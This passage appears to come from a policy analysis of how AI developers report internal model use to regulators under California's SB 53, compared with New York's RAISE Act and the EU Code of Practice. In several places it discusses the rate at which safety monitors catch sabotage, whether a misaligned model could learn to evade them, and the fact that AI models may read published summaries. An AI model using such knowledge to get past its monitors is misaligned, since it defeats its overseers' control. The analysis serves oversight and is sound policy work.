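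A company's fear of embarrassment is harder to address. Charnock and colleagues accept that secrecy can't stop a regulator from judging a company's practices inadequate, but they argue that identifying a dangerous practice is in the company's own interest because it can fix the problem before it causes an incident. This is convincing when writing the report reveals something the company didn't know. When the company already knows, it could fix the problem without telling anyone, and telling Cal OES mainly adds legal risk.

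The security objection depends on how detailed the summary is. The specimen gives the rate at which the monitor catches sabotage, but not how the monitor works or which nine attempts got past it. A thief or a misaligned model would learn that the monitor is imperfect, which they would already expect, but not how to get around it. Some facts, such as that a control doesn't exist yet, would be sensitive at any level of detail. For those, Charnock and colleagues rely on the secure transfer methods that auditors already use.

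### Burden and box-ticking

Neither proposal estimates what its reports would cost. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come when a company first inventories its internal models, and less afterwards if it already writes system cards. They concede some of the tests they want are hard to run reliably. Under Delaney and colleagues' proposal, developers could reuse recent results that are still valid and leave out items that don't matter for their models. Reports triggered by changes could be a heavier burden than quarterly ones. Charnock and colleagues worry that such changes may be frequent enough to make companies rush.

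A detailed list might also turn the summary into a form that companies fill in without thinking. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That pace of change is a fair reason not to write particular tests into a statute. Charnock and colleagues think two of the tests they recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be getting too easy for the best models. They also recognise that developers could treat any proposed standard as a ceiling.

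Delaney and colleagues want each report to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any evidence it leaves out. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, it explained that the model's limited abilities as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary. These requirements would still apply after a particular test became outdated. A company could still write a weak counterargument, but an official would be more likely to notice a weak one than a missing one.

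### Claims that nobody can check

Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator without access to a company's models may struggle to confirm what the company reports. Delaney and colleagues say that the value of reporting depends on how well regulators can assess it. Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex with the prompts, the software around the model and the scoring rules, so that others could repeat each test. Cal OES couldn't repeat the tests without access to the model. Charnock and colleagues put more hope in outside reviews such as METR's assessment of four companies.

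Exact figures help even before anyone checks them, because somebody could later prove them wrong. An employee or auditor can compare "58%" with the company's records, but "regular review" gives them little to check. SB 53's ban on false statements is therefore easier to apply to the second specimen than to the first. That gives the state a good reason to want figures, though it also gives a cautious company another reason to avoid them.

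### A redacted version for the public

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish the summaries they already send to the state, with the sensitive parts removed. They prefer a regular public report to a section in each system card, because a system card may omit internal work unrelated to the model it describes.

The developer of Alder-3 could publish the date staff began using it, the tasks it does, the rating and the share of code that people reviewed, and withhold the monitoring figures. This voluntary disclosure would restore some of what the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required. Delaney and colleagues add that whoever redacts the summary should remember that AI models may read the published version.

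Publishing a version of the summary would take little extra work, since the document would already exist, but companies with bad figures would have the least reason to do it. SB 53's rule that a developer must explain its redactions probably wouldn't apply, because the law doesn't require companies to publish the summary, so readers might not know that anything was missing. Cal OES could compare the public version with the confidential one, which would take an official perhaps an hour per company.

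### What Europe and New York ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is more specific than SB 53. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also describe their security measures and explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable.

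The European duty is most doubtful for models that never leave the company, which are also the models for which California's summary matters most. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. The Act covers providers that put AI systems "into service", which could include a company's own use, but it has exceptions for scientific research and for work on models before they reach the market.

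New York's law is much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 to align it with SB 53, effective 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The codified law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), uses the same phrase as SB 53, requiring large developers to send the state "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

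The two laws require substantially the same contents in the summary but differ in what the state can do with it, so Delaney and colleagues are only partly right to describe the laws as substantially identical. The table draws on the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and its Assembly counterpart, which the Senate also hosts.

| | California | New York |
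|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule other than every three months | The developer sets it and tells Cal OES | The office must agree to it |
| Sharing with other government bodies | SB 53 doesn't say | Allowed at the office's discretion |
| Attorney General | No stated right to see a summary | The office must consider sending summaries, as appropriate |
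| List of covered companies | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, and the office publishes their names |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's bill exempts internal-use reports under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, though a journalist's lawyer might try to use it to get the reports.

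*Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) also lets New York's office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could use this power to specify what a summary must contain, perhaps with a template based on one of the two research proposals. SB 53 doesn't expressly give Cal OES a similar power. But the same few companies will probably file in both states and would have little reason to write two accounts of the same assessment. If New York required figures, Cal OES might well start receiving them too.
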